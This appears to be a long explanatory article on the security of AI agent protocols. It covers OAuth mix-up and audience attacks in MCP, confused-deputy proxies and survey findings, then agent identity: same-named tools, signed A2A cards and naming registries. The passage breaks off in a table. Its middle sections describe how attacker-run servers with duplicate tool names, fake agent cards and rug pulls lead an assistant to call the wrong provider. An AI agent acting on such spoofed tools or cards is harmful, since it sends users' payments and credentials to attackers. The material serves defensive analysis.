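A SAML login establishes who Ana is. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind MCP's authorization rules, lets Ana give a program limited access to her account at another service without giving it her password. Part of the exchange passes through her browser, and a program that deals with several services can be wrong about which one sent a message and may then send a credential to the wrong server.

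### How an OAuth authorization works

Suppose Ana wants her assistant to book trips through a travel company's MCP server. In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client and the MCP server is the resource server. An authorization server checks who Ana is, obtains her consent and issues access tokens, which let their holder use a service within stated limits. The travel company may run the authorization server itself or use one run by another company.

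In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which is part of the official specification, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The assistant sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The assistant fetches that document and then the authorization server's metadata, a description that lists the web address (endpoint) for each later step.
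3. If the assistant has no client ID with this authorization server, it obtains one.
4. The assistant opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the client ID and a redirect address, to which the browser should return afterwards.
5. Ana logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorization code, a string that works only once.
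7. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server's token endpoint and receives an access token.
8. The assistant includes the token in every request to the MCP server.

Because the code passes through the browser, another program might intercept it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes the code useless by itself. The assistant generates a new secret for each authorization and sends a value derived from it in step 4. In step 7 it sends the secret, and the authorization server checks that the earlier value was derived from it. Another value, called state, comes back with the code so that the assistant can match the response to its own request.

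### The mix-up attack

In the original OAuth 2.0 standard, the response in step 6 does not identify the authorization server that sent it. A client that uses several authorization servers therefore has to remember which one it contacted and assume the response came from there.

In a mix-up attack, that assumption is false. An attacker controls one of the authorization servers that Ana's assistant uses, and arranges for a response from the travel company's honest server to arrive while the assistant is waiting for one from the attacker's. The assistant attributes the code in that response to the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange it for a token, which gives the attacker a code for Ana's travel account. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant sends its PKCE secret along with the code. The attack can succeed even if the assistant parses every message correctly, because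 the assistant misidentifies the server that sent the response.

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, found the attack while trying to prove that OAuth was secure. Most earlier researchers had looked for errors in particular products. Fett and colleagues instead built a detailed mathematical model of browsers and web servers, added OAuth with the recommended precautions, and tried to prove that an attacker could not reach a user's data, log in as the user, or make a user's session work with the attacker's account.

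The proof at first failed because of four attacks, all of which the researchers confirmed on real software. The mix-up and one other attack each broke both of the first two properties. The proof succeeded once the researchers added fixes for all four to the model. It applies only to software that follows the recommended precautions, and it does not automatically extend to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Christian Mainka, Vladislav Mladenov and Jörg Schwenk had described related attacks on OpenID Connect, and the later standard credits both papers.

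### How the issuer parameter reveals a mix-up

That standard is RFC 9207, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022), published in March 2022. It adds a field called `iss`, short for issuer, to the response in step 6. The field contains the authorization server's issuer identifier, a web address that also appears in the server's metadata. The client compares this value with the identifier of the server it sent the request to. In Ana's case, the assistant expects the attacker's identifier but finds the travel company's, so it must reject the response and not send the code anywhere.

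The field isn't signed, and Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue that it doesn't need to be, because in a mix-up attack the response comes unaltered from an honest server. An attacker who could alter the response could also read the authorization code in it, and so wouldn't need a mix-up attack.

The two identifiers must match character by character. MCP forbids clients from normalizing them first, for example by changing capital letters in the host name or dropping a final slash. Any difference in spelling counts as a different server, so two programs can't disagree about the canonical form of an address. If a server spells its own identifier inconsistently, the login fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

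The comparison is reliable only if the client recorded the right identifier. If the attacker's metadata could list the travel company's identifier, the two values would match and the check would miss the mix-up. A client therefore has to verify that the identifier in the metadata belongs to the address it fetched the metadata from, and it must never accept the same identifier for two servers.

### Tokens accepted by the wrong service

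A service may also accept a token that was issued for a different service. A token's audience is the service it was issued for, but most access tokens work for whoever holds them. Suppose Ana's employer uses one authorization server for room booking and payroll, and the payroll server checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired. The booking server receives Ana's token with each of her requests, so its operator could use the token to read her salary.

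RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, addresses this by having the client name the intended service in a field called `resource`, so the authorization server can restrict the token to that service. MCP requires clients to send the field in steps 4 and 7, and requires MCP servers to reject tokens that were not issued specifically for them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the benefit depends on the authorization server supporting the feature. Clients must send the field even if the authorization server ignores it, in which case the MCP server has to verify some other way that a token is meant for it.

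MCP's rules for these addresses are looser than its rules for issuer identifiers. It recommends that programs accept capital letters in the host name, and it permits a final slash but advises against one. A client and a server can therefore write the same audience differently. The most likely result is that the server rejects a valid token, but a developer who then loosens the comparison could make the server accept tokens it should reject.

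MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. The server must instead get a separate token from that service's authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol, a client with a token for the other service could bypass the MCP server's limits and monitoring, and the service's logs might attribute requests to the wrong party.

Audience checks also matter in a draft MCP extension for large organisations, in which a company's identity provider decides by policy which servers an employee's assistant may use, without asking the employee for approval at the time. The identity provider issues a signed statement, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* criticised the draft in March 2026 for leaving some checks unstated, including whether the authorization server and the MCP server named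 in the statement belong together. Many servers use the same permission names, such as `files:read`, so without these checks a statement meant for a harmless server could give access to a sensitive one. Doyensec proposed additions to the draft.

### Audience injection

A client can also address its own credentials to the wrong server. Some clients prove their identity to an authorization server with a signed statement instead of a password. The statement contains the client ID and an audience, which is the intended recipient, so that one server can't reuse it at another. In *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a July 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) describe how this protection fails.

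The weakness arises because many OAuth standards allow or encourage clients to identify the audience by the address of the server's token endpoint. The client usually learns that address from the server's own metadata, and a malicious server can list an honest server's endpoint as its own. The client then signs a statement that is valid at the honest server but may deliver it to the malicious one, whose operator can use it to impersonate the client.

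This can happen only to a client that uses the same signing key and client ID with both servers and presents such statements at endpoints other than the token endpoint. The preferred remedy is to use the server's verified issuer identifier as the only audience. Some existing authorization servers accept only their token endpoint's address as the audience, and for those Würtele and colleagues recommend a separate key for each server. Their document is still a working draft, so its requirements may change.

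The draft also extends the mix-up attack to services that manage many OAuth connections for their users, such as agentic AI services. Such a service may let outsiders contribute sets of tools and their OAuth settings. If those settings consist of individual endpoint addresses, there may be no issuer identifier to check. The draft therefore requires the service to give each connection its own identifier and to check it when a response arrives. The issuer check can replace this only if, among other conditions, the service looks up a server's endpoints from its issuer identifier at the time of use. A service that uses a server's metadata only once, to fill in a settings form, remains vulnerable.

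### Why MCP raises the risk

A website with a few "log in with" buttons uses authorization servers that its developers chose in advance. An MCP client may use dozens, depending on which tools its user connects. The MCP server also names the authorization server in step 1, so connecting to a malicious MCP server may also bring in a malicious authorization server. Model Context Protocol describes mix-up attacks as "more prevalent" where one client uses many servers. It gives no count of attacks, but a mix-up is possible only when a client uses more than one authorization server.

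Emily Lauber, who works on identity products at Microsoft, led the MCP working group on the problem. In *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, she adds that clients and authorization servers often don't know in advance which counterparts they will connect to. She explains that a mix-up is hard to notice because the honest server receives a request that appears to come from a client it trusts, the client completes the only authorization it was expecting, and the user sees the right data at the end.

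According to Fett and colleagues, developers using conventional OAuth usually register a client with each authorization server by hand. That is impractical for a client that may connect to any server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) says that the most common case is a client and authorization server with no prior relationship. Besides manual registration, it offers two ways for a client to identify itself.

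With dynamic client registration, the client sends its name and redirect addresses to the authorization server and immediately receives a client ID. Model Context Protocol lists several drawbacks. Each copy of an application typically gets its own ID, so an administrator may see thousands of records for one application. Anyone can fill the server's database with registrations, and a client can't check whether its ID is still valid.

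The newer method is the client ID metadata document. The client ID is a web address that leads to a JSON document with the client's name and redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that it contains the same ID. A stranger can't add a redirect address to somebody else's document, so a familiar ID is harder to misuse. But desktop programs usually receive the code at `localhost`, which means "this computer", and another program on Ana's machine could listen there instead. Metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves, so authorization servers must show the user the host name of the redirect address.

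This method also rules out an older defence against mix-ups, in which a client uses a different redirect address for each authorization server so that it can tell which server a response belongs to. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, notes that a fixed document can't list an address for every server the client might meet. Dynamic registration would allow it, but with a heavy operational burden. Her proposal therefore relied on the issuer field.

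### What the revisions changed

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes the changes in each later revision and warns that older servers may not have adopted them.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None: developers make their own arrangements |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0 |
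| June 2025 | MCP servers become OAuth resource servers, and clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents become a recommended way to register |
| July 2026 | Clients must check an issuer that is present, and dynamic registration is deprecated |

Under the July 2026 revision, a client must record the authorization server's issuer identifier before it opens the browser. Authorization servers "SHOULD include the `iss` parameter in authorization responses, including error responses", and those that do must announce it in their metadata. The client's required next step depends on the metadata and the response.

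| Does the metadata announce the issuer field? | Is an issuer in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

The last row leaves a gap. In a mix-up, the client has the attacker's metadata, which need not list the field as supported, but the response comes from the honest server. If that server includes its issuer, the comparison fails and the client stops. If it doesn't, the client proceeds and sends the code to the attacker. A client that follows every rule can therefore still leak a code when the honest server doesn't follow the recommendation.

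Lauber proposed only recommending that servers send the issuer field, because many do not yet do so. A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require it, and clients will then have to reject responses without an issuer. For now, sending the issuer is optional for servers. Clients that follow the July revision must already validate it, although Dhamsania advises companies to do so before it becomes mandatory.

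The revision departs from RFC 9207 in the third row. RFC 9207 recommends that clients discard a response that includes the issuer field if the server has not announced the field, though clients may decide otherwise. Lauber notes that servers often start sending the field before their operators update the metadata. Rejecting those responses would block legitimate logins without making anyone safer, because the client can compare the issuer anyway.

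A second change concerns stored credentials, such as a client ID and secret from an earlier registration. Clients "MUST associate those credentials with the specific authorization server that issued them", using its issuer identifier as the key. Suppose the travel company's MCP server starts to name a different authorization server. A client that had stored its secret under the MCP server's name might send it to the new authorization server, which could be malicious. The July revision forbids this and requires the client to register again. If somebody registered the client by hand, the client should show an error. Client IDs based on metadata documents work with any authorization server, so they need no new registration.

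Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision's authorization changes clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP and introduce no new ideas. For example, researchers described the attack behind the issuer check in 2016, and the remedy had been a standard for four years by the time of the revision. Authorization also remains optional in MCP, so a public server that asks for no credentials can comply with the specification. Servers reached over HTTP should follow the authorization rules if they support authorization, while programs on the user's own machine get their credentials from their environment.

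### One client identity for many clients

Many MCP servers provide access to a service that existed before MCP. According to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, developers often build these servers as proxies because MCP clients need to register automatically, which the service's own authorization server rarely allows. Of 660 authorization server endpoints Obsidian tested, 27 (4%) supported dynamic registration. The MCP server therefore acts as an authorization server for MCP clients, and its operator manually registers it once as a single client of the existing service.

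Suppose the travel company's MCP server connects to an airline in this way. Ana approves her assistant's access, and the airline's authorization server records her consent for the MCP server, the only client visible to it. Later, a program Ana doesn't know starts an authorization in her browser through the same MCP server. The airline receives the same client ID, finds her earlier consent and does not ask again. Unless the MCP server asks for her consent itself, the unknown program can gain access to her flights. The MCP server is then a confused deputy, because it uses authority that Ana granted for one client on behalf of another.

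The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work: the proxy uses one fixed client ID, it lets clients register dynamically, the service stores earlier consent, and the proxy doesn't obtain consent for each client. The proxy's developer has the most control over the last condition. The guidance requires the proxy to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before contacting the service. The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the redirect address.

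The specification's own rule is narrower, since it requires consent only for "each dynamically registered client". The rule's purpose still applies after dynamic registration is deprecated, because a proxy that accepts metadata documents also presents one client ID to the airline. The proxy therefore has to ask Ana for consent to each new client.

Würtele and colleagues describe the same problem in other OAuth systems, where an intermediary serves many applications through one registration. They propose two solutions. Each application can have its own registration with the service, which lets the service ask for consent correctly and shows the user at most one consent page, but someone has to register every application with every service. Alternatively, the intermediary can ask for consent itself, which avoids those registrations but may require the user to approve twice. Neither solution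 requires changes to the service's authorization server.

### What Obsidian Security reported

In July and August 2025, Obsidian reported flaws of this kind in the MCP servers of several well-known organisations, and the vendors fixed them in late September. The root causes differed, but in each case a user who opened a malicious link could lose control of an account connected to the MCP server.

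One company, which Obsidian does not name, had no consent page on its MCP server and had configured its authorization server to trust that MCP server without asking the user. The MCP server also passed on the underlying service's token, so anyone who obtained the token could bypass MCP and use the service directly.

The payments company Square did ask for consent on its MCP server, but it did not tie the approval to the browser where someone gave it, so the server could not tell whether the same person approved a client and later completed the authorization. Würtele and colleagues describe a similar fault in other OAuth clients and explain that PKCE can't detect it, because PKCE connects the authorization request to the token request, and the two can be consistent even when the wrong person completes them.

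Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register. It did not apply to clients that had registered earlier, so they could still exploit the flaw.

The website builder Wix recorded the user's approval in a cookie but did not restrict the cookie to the host that set it, so a compromised site elsewhere under Wix's domain could have replaced it. Obsidian showed this in a local test that simulated such a site. A real attack would also require a weakness in another site under Wix's domain, which Obsidian did not demonstrate.

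MCP's maintainers added guidance on these risks on 25 November 2025. Obsidian expects metadata documents to reduce the need for proxies, because they would let a service accept unfamiliar MCP clients directly. When Obsidian wrote, only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported them.

### What a survey of public servers found

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured how common authentication flaws were in MCP servers on the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026). They collected 28,715 possible addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one had been misidentified.

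| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The servers without authentication let any client use their tools. Most of those the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% does not measure exposed private information. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

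The researchers then tested the OAuth servers for flaws, but only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because manual registration would have taken too long. They excluded 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 573 that they could not test and seven that behaved abnormally, which left 119. Their software recorded the traffic of an ordinary MCP client, reconstructed each complete authorization, and checked it for nine types of flaw. It raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data.

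| Category | Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Requires PKCE from the MCP client but omits it towards the service behind | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Does not protect the return address it stores in the state value | 7 |
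| Clients on users' machines | Lets a client omit PKCE or use a weak form | 81 |
| Clients on users' machines | Does not show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
| General OAuth errors | Does not check the redirect address strictly | 28 |
| General OAuth errors | Reuses an authorization code | 6 |
| General OAuth errors | Has a missing or predictable state value | 3 |

Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw. 115 had a registration flaw, 102 had a flaw related to clients on users' machines, and 34 had a general OAuth error. In 81 of the servers, authorization was delegated, meaning that the MCP server was itself a client of another service, and 18 of these had a flaw in the delegation. The counts in the table add up to 335, ten more than the study's total of 325, and the study does not explain the difference.

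The most common flaw is that a server accepts any redirect address from a client that registers dynamically. This goes little beyond the purpose of dynamic registration, which is to let unknown clients register. It causes harm when a user approves a malicious client and the server sends the authorization code to that client's address. This is more likely on the 72 servers whose consent page doesn't show where the code will go. Seven of the nine vulnerability numbers that the researchers obtained were for this flaw, which suggests that the danger was more than theoretical.

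The sample is also biased towards flawed servers. All 119 tested servers let unknown clients register dynamically, and the researchers had to leave out 316 others because of strict company access controls. The tested servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers found and are probably less protected than the rest, so the finding that all of them were flawed can't be extended to MCP servers in general.

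OAuth implementations outside MCP also have a poor record. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among the providers that supported PKCE, 43% let a client avoid it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. MCP appears to have worsened an existing problem, although the two samples differ too much for a precise comparison.

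Zhou and colleagues attribute the flaws partly to how quickly MCP went from no authorization rules to a full OAuth framework. Many developers seem to have implemented just enough for clients to connect. The study predates the July 2026 revision and tested servers, so it does not show how many clients check the issuer. It also did not test whether servers reject tokens issued for another service. The frequency of mix-ups and audience confusion in MCP is therefore still unknown.

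*Exposed by Design* (2026), a scan from August, found that 380 of 414 audited MCP servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from the May study is 69.55%, not 40.55%, because both count servers protected by a fixed token or key. Some of the fixed tokens in the August scan were empty or easy to guess, so those servers were no better protected than servers with no authentication.

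## How does an agent know which tool or agent a name refers to?

An OAuth client can verify that a response came from the server it contacted, but that does not help if it contacted the wrong server. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to hand a business trip to Sunway Travel, the company her employer uses. Before login, the assistant has to turn that name into a web address, and more than one agent may use the name Sunway Travel.

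### Name, identifier, control and trust

"Sunway Travel" is a display name, which is text for people to read, and any number of agents can use it. The domain name `sunway.example` is a unique identifier, because only one party can hold it at a time. A web certificate lets that party prove control of the domain to anyone who connects, but it doesn't show that the party is honest or competent. A stranger could register a similar domain, get a valid certificate for it and run an agent called Sunway Travel. The assistant needs other evidence that a domain's holder deserves Ana's trust, such as her employer's contract, which helps only if it gives the domain as well as the company's name.

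Programs go wrong when they use one of these in place of another, for example when they choose an agent by its display name or treat a valid certificate as a recommendation.

### One tool name, two providers

Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when an MCP client connects to two servers that offer tools with the same name. In their scenario, a financial institution's assistant authorises payments to merchants. One server belonged to the approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. The attacker's tool returned a plausible approval and left a marker so the researchers could tell which tool had run. They assumed the attacker could get a server listed beside the genuine one, or add a tool to a server the client already used, but could not break into machines or intercept traffic.

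The client collected both servers' tools into one list and ran the same payment request 100 times under each of seven conditions. The researchers counted every call that went to the attacker while the genuine server was available.

| How the client chose | What varied | Wrong-provider calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed configuration | Genuine server listed first | 0 |
| First match in a fixed configuration | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
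| First match in a directory of servers | File names put the genuine server first | 0 |
| First match in a directory of servers | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 |
| Best match between request and description | Genuine tool's description looked more trustworthy | 0 |
| Best match between request and description | Attacker's description looked more trustworthy | 100 |
| Best match, with a random choice between equals | Attacker copied the genuine description | 52 |

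The first six results are all 0 or 100 because the rules are deterministic, so one trial would have been as informative as 100. The last result, 52, is what a coin toss between two equal candidates would produce, since the expected number of wrong calls is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. It therefore reflects the tie-breaking rule, not how convincing the copy was. With *n* identical tools, one of them the attacker's, the expected share of wrong calls would be 1/*n*.

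The experiment shows that a client can use MCP as designed and still call the wrong provider. A single wrong call would have been enough to show this. MCP has no standard mechanism that ties a tool to its provider when several servers are connected. Choosing a tool by its description is no substitute, because each server's operator writes the descriptions of its own tools.

The results can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the selection rules themselves, used a scoring formula instead of a language model to choose tools, and tested no deployed client. A real client might refuse duplicate names, ask the user, or list each tool with a label for its server. Such labels would prevent the tie, though somebody would still have to make sure the label "bank payments" leads to the approved provider. Anbiaee and colleagues propose certificates or signatures that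 bind each tool to its provider, but leave the design to future work.

### What an agent card contains

When the assistant hands a task to another agent through A2A, it relies on that agent's card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A server to provide one. The card contains the agent's name, description, skills and accepted login methods, along with the addresses where clients can send tasks, listed in order of preference. It can also name the organisation providing the agent. The provider writes all of this information itself. A client can fetch the card from a standard path on the agent's domain, find it in a catalogue, or receive it from an administrator.

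One card can therefore involve several identities. In the specification's sample, the provider's website and the task addresses are on different domains, which is not suspicious in itself because companies often use outside hosting. But if a log records the provider's name while a firewall checks the task address, the same agent can appear under two different identities.

The address may not be enough to identify an agent either. Rohit Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that one server can host agents for several customers and distinguish them by a `tenant` field, which has no defined format. A program that compares agents by address alone would treat two such tenants as one agent. An agent may also offer an extended card to logged-in clients, so a checker that has not logged in can see fewer skills than the client it protects.

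### What a signature on a card establishes

Under the current A2A specification, agent cards "MAY be digitally signed". The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Version 0.3 introduced the signature field, and version 1.0, from 2026, defined exactly how to compute and check a signature. In their assessment of protocol risks, Anbiaee and colleagues describe A2A cards as unsigned, which is true by default but overlooks the option to sign them.

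Evidence from another agent protocol suggests that leaving signatures optional weakens security. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested an implementation of the Agent Communication Protocol, where operators can choose whether to enforce message signatures. Without strict enforcement, the tests produced integrity failures and data leaks.

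To verify an A2A card, a client has to reproduce the canonical form that the provider signed, and default values make this difficult. The canonical form must include `"streaming": false` if the provider wrote it and omit the field if the provider left it out, even though both can mean the same thing to a client. The specification's detailed rules make this distinction, but under its short list of verification steps, clients remove properties with default values. A developer who followed only the short list would drop the explicit `false`, compute a different text, and reject a valid card. Rejecting a valid card is safe unless an operator responds by turning verification off.

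A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the card's contents, but not who that holder is. A card can include the web address of its own public key, and anyone can create a key pair, publish the public key and sign a card with the private one. The client therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the key belongs to Sunway Travel. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes a signature as binding the card to "a key the client already trusts". A web certificate authenticates only the connection, but a signature also lets a client check a card that it has stored or received through a registry.

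Ghumare makes the same distinction: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." After verifying the signature, the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation that holds the signing key.

Many published cards have more basic problems. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports an August survey of every reachable host in the publisher's catalogue of programming interfaces. The survey did not cover agents on private networks. It found cards from 65 organisations, but a client that follows the specification could read the cards of only ten. Others had a field in the wrong format or no card at the standard path. A client that uses a card from one of the other 55 has to guess what the organisation meant, so two clients can interpret the same card differently.

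Version 0.3 moved the card to a new path, and version 1.0 replaced the single task address with a list, so a company that publishes a new card without removing the old one may send old and new clients to different addresses.

### Look-alikes and changes after approval

Anbiaee and colleagues describe attackers who register an MCP server under a name similar to a familiar server's. A client that relies on names and descriptions has no other way to tell the two apart. Domain names have the same weakness, since two names can differ by one letter or use look-alike letters from different alphabets. A certificate does not reveal the imitation, because the certificate authority checks only that the requester controls the exact name in the request.

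Attackers can imitate A2A cards more closely. Ghumare cites work by the security company Palo Alto Networks on fake cards that are identical to a trusted agent's card except for the address where clients send tasks. Comparing the name, description and skills would not reveal the fake. The changed address would invalidate the original signature, but that protects only clients that require a signature from a key they know.

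An agent can also change after somebody has approved it. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a provider behaves well until others depend on its tool or agent, and then changes it. A signature on the card doesn't prevent this, because the same provider can sign the new card. A client could store a hash of the approved card and ask for approval again when the hash changes. This would detect a new address or skill, but not a new model or program behind an unchanged card.

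Cached cards can also be out of date. The A2A specification recommends that clients cache cards and check for changes using a marker called an ETag, which the server can derive from the card's version number. If the provider edits the card without raising that number, the server will report no change, and clients with the old copy will keep using it while new clients read the new one. Permissions can also outlast a change, because A2A does not require clients to authenticate again when an agent's capabilities change, according to Anbiaee and colleagues.

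### Who vouches for an identifier

Several proposals would give agents identifiers that are harder to confuse than display names.

| Identifier | Who vouches for it | How two components can differ | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | A domain registry records the holder, and a certificate authority checks control | They receive different or outdated DNS answers, or treat spellings differently | The holder removes the record, the authority revokes the certificate, or the registration lapses |
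| Decentralised identifier | The holder, by signing with a key listed in the identifier's document | They read different copies of that document | The holder deactivates it, if the method allows this |
| Registry entry | The registry's operator | They consult different registries, or one has an old copy | The operator deletes the entry |
| Agent Name Service name | A registration authority, after checking control of a domain | They differ over DNS answers or over which version of the agent a name means | The authority revokes the registration |

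Domain names are the most familiar option. Most organisations have one, and the Domain Name System (DNS) already translates them into network addresses. But organisations rent domains and can lose them. If Sunway Travel lets its registration lapse, the next holder can get a valid certificate, and a client that stored its approval under the domain name will accept the new holder. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter's overview of the proposals, describes DNSid, a scheme proposed by Identity Digital, which operates more than 34 million domains. DNSid would keep the party responsible for an agent traceable after a change of key or domain holder.

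In Groundmark, another project in the newsletter's overview, an agent signs its requests, and its public key is in the DNS. There is no central registration office. A separate identity service confirms details about the operator and must disclose how it checked them. This separates proof of control from claims about the operator and lets the recipient judge how good the evidence is.

The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard. Each identifier points to a document that lists public keys, and the holder proves control by signing with a matching private key. Each kind of identifier has its own method for finding and changing the document. Some methods use a public ledger, while others use a web address, which makes the identifier depend on a domain name. If the holder loses the keys, recovery depends on the method, and there may be no operator who can help.

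Anbiaee and colleagues give this protocol their lowest ratings for impersonation and naming collisions, because its identifiers are unique and tied to keys. They also warn that agents in the protocol's open discovery describe their own abilities, so a malicious agent can still pose as a reputable one. Unique identifiers don't prevent this, because the deception relies on the display name and the claims attached to the identifier. A strong identifier also gives no protection if a component fails to check it. Louck and colleagues found serious authentication and authorization failures at a gateway in CORAL, an agent protocol that uses decentralised identifiers and blockchain wallets.

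Agent naming services combine a registry with certificates. In the original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority validates the legal entity behind an agent, has a certificate issued, and handles renewal and revocation. The second version is based on the DNS. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an authority that verifies domain ownership through ACME, the protocol that many websites use to get certificates automatically. Automation makes registration easier, but verifying domain ownership gives less assurance about who is behind an agent than checking the legal entity does. ANS also keeps a public log of registrations, which can't prevent mistaken or fraudulent ones but lets others discover them.

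The abbreviation "ANS" is also ambiguous. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026) defines an unrelated service that links names beginning with `agent://` to cryptographic identities on a peer-to-peer network. A developer who reads only that a product "supports ANS" can't tell which of the two services it supports.

### The standards work in late 2026

None of these schemes was a finished, generally accepted standard by late November 2026. The Linux Foundation took on ANS as a project on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The ANS specification consists of seven documents, all numbered 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) notes that the announcement describes the specification as formalised, while the project's site labels the documents drafts. On 16 November, an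 employee of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped develop ANS, proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not adopted the change by 19 November.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) now has a working group on the subject, known as DAWN. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), was last updated on 22 October. The group will specify how a client obtains basic public information about an agent, such as where to reach it and which protocol it uses. The charter covers discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and between parties that already have a trust relationship. Its scope includes protecting the integrity of the information exchanged, but excludes managing agents' identities, evaluating trust and searching the whole internet. DAWN will therefore help Ana's assistant find the address that belongs to an identifier, but not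 decide whether the identifier's holder is the right company.

Participants had argued over that boundary in Vienna in July. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), M. Usama Sardar thought it made little sense to exclude trust, because some of the agents that a client discovers on the open internet will be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible for the session, insisted that the group could succeed only with a narrow scope. Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to drop worldwide discovery because he considered it unsolvable, and Eric Rescorla called the question of whether to use DNS "comically premature". Steven Mih objected that many developers' agents have no domain name, and asked the group not to treat them as second class.

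Other groups handle the missing parts. In slides from a related IETF session that month, questions about agents' identities go to one working group and questions about authorization go to another, while A2A and MCP themselves are at the Linux Foundation. Naveed Ihsanullah of Identity Digital warned in Vienna that many designs assume identities will stay constant or that somebody else will supply them. He wanted DAWN to list the identity properties it depends on, and who is responsible for each, before designing a protocol.

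### For and against central registries

A central registry could enforce unique names, which neither MCP nor A2A does across servers. It could also reject malformed cards on submission. API Evangelist attributes the many unreadable cards partly to the lack of any validator or registry that would report mistakes to publishers. The registry's operator could remove a fraudulent entry for every client that checks the registry, and could list agents that have no domain. A registry could also help clients search for agents. Toerless Eckert said in Vienna that no discovery protocol he knew of could handle complex queries about what agents offer, but that a large database could. Ghumare notes that companies with many agents already have to build or buy such an index because A2A has no standard registry.

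The main objection to a central registry is about who would control it. Schott and Williams (2026), in *AI Agent Discovery*, warned the IETF that proprietary registries could lock in their users, fragment the internet and raise problems of national sovereignty. They proposed building on the DNS, where each organisation publishes its own entries. A mistake by a central operator, or a break-in at its offices, could also mislead every client that relies on it. And if several companies each run a registry, the same name can again refer to different agents in different registries.

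The supporters of DNS have interests of their own. Verisign, which runs the registry for .com, has proposed new DNS record types for agents, and CircleID's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* presents them as a way for organisations to use the trust they have built in their domain names. *Every Agent Needs a Name*, also on CircleID, questions the commercial motives of the domain industry. DNS also relies on registries, with one operator for each ending such as .com. Unlike a proprietary agent registry, though, it has public rules, and many companies sell names in it.

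The problem is easier inside one organisation, as Rosenberg argued. Ana's employer could keep a directory of approved agents with each one's domain and public key, so that it both decides whom to trust and controls the names. That directory covers only the first step in booking her trip. If Sunway Travel's agent passes the flight booking to an airline's agent, Sunway's agent looks up the airline in its own directory, which Ana's employer has never seen.

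## On whose behalf is an agent acting, and can the receiver tell?

When Sunway's agent asks the airline for a seat, the request concerns Ana, but she did not write it. She typed one sentence to her assistant, and two agents run by different organisations turned it into a booking request. The airline has to decide whether to accept the request, whom to charge and whom to contact if something goes wrong, and these decisions can depend on different identities.

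### The identities behind one booking

| Identity | In Ana's booking | How the airline might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | An account name in an access token |
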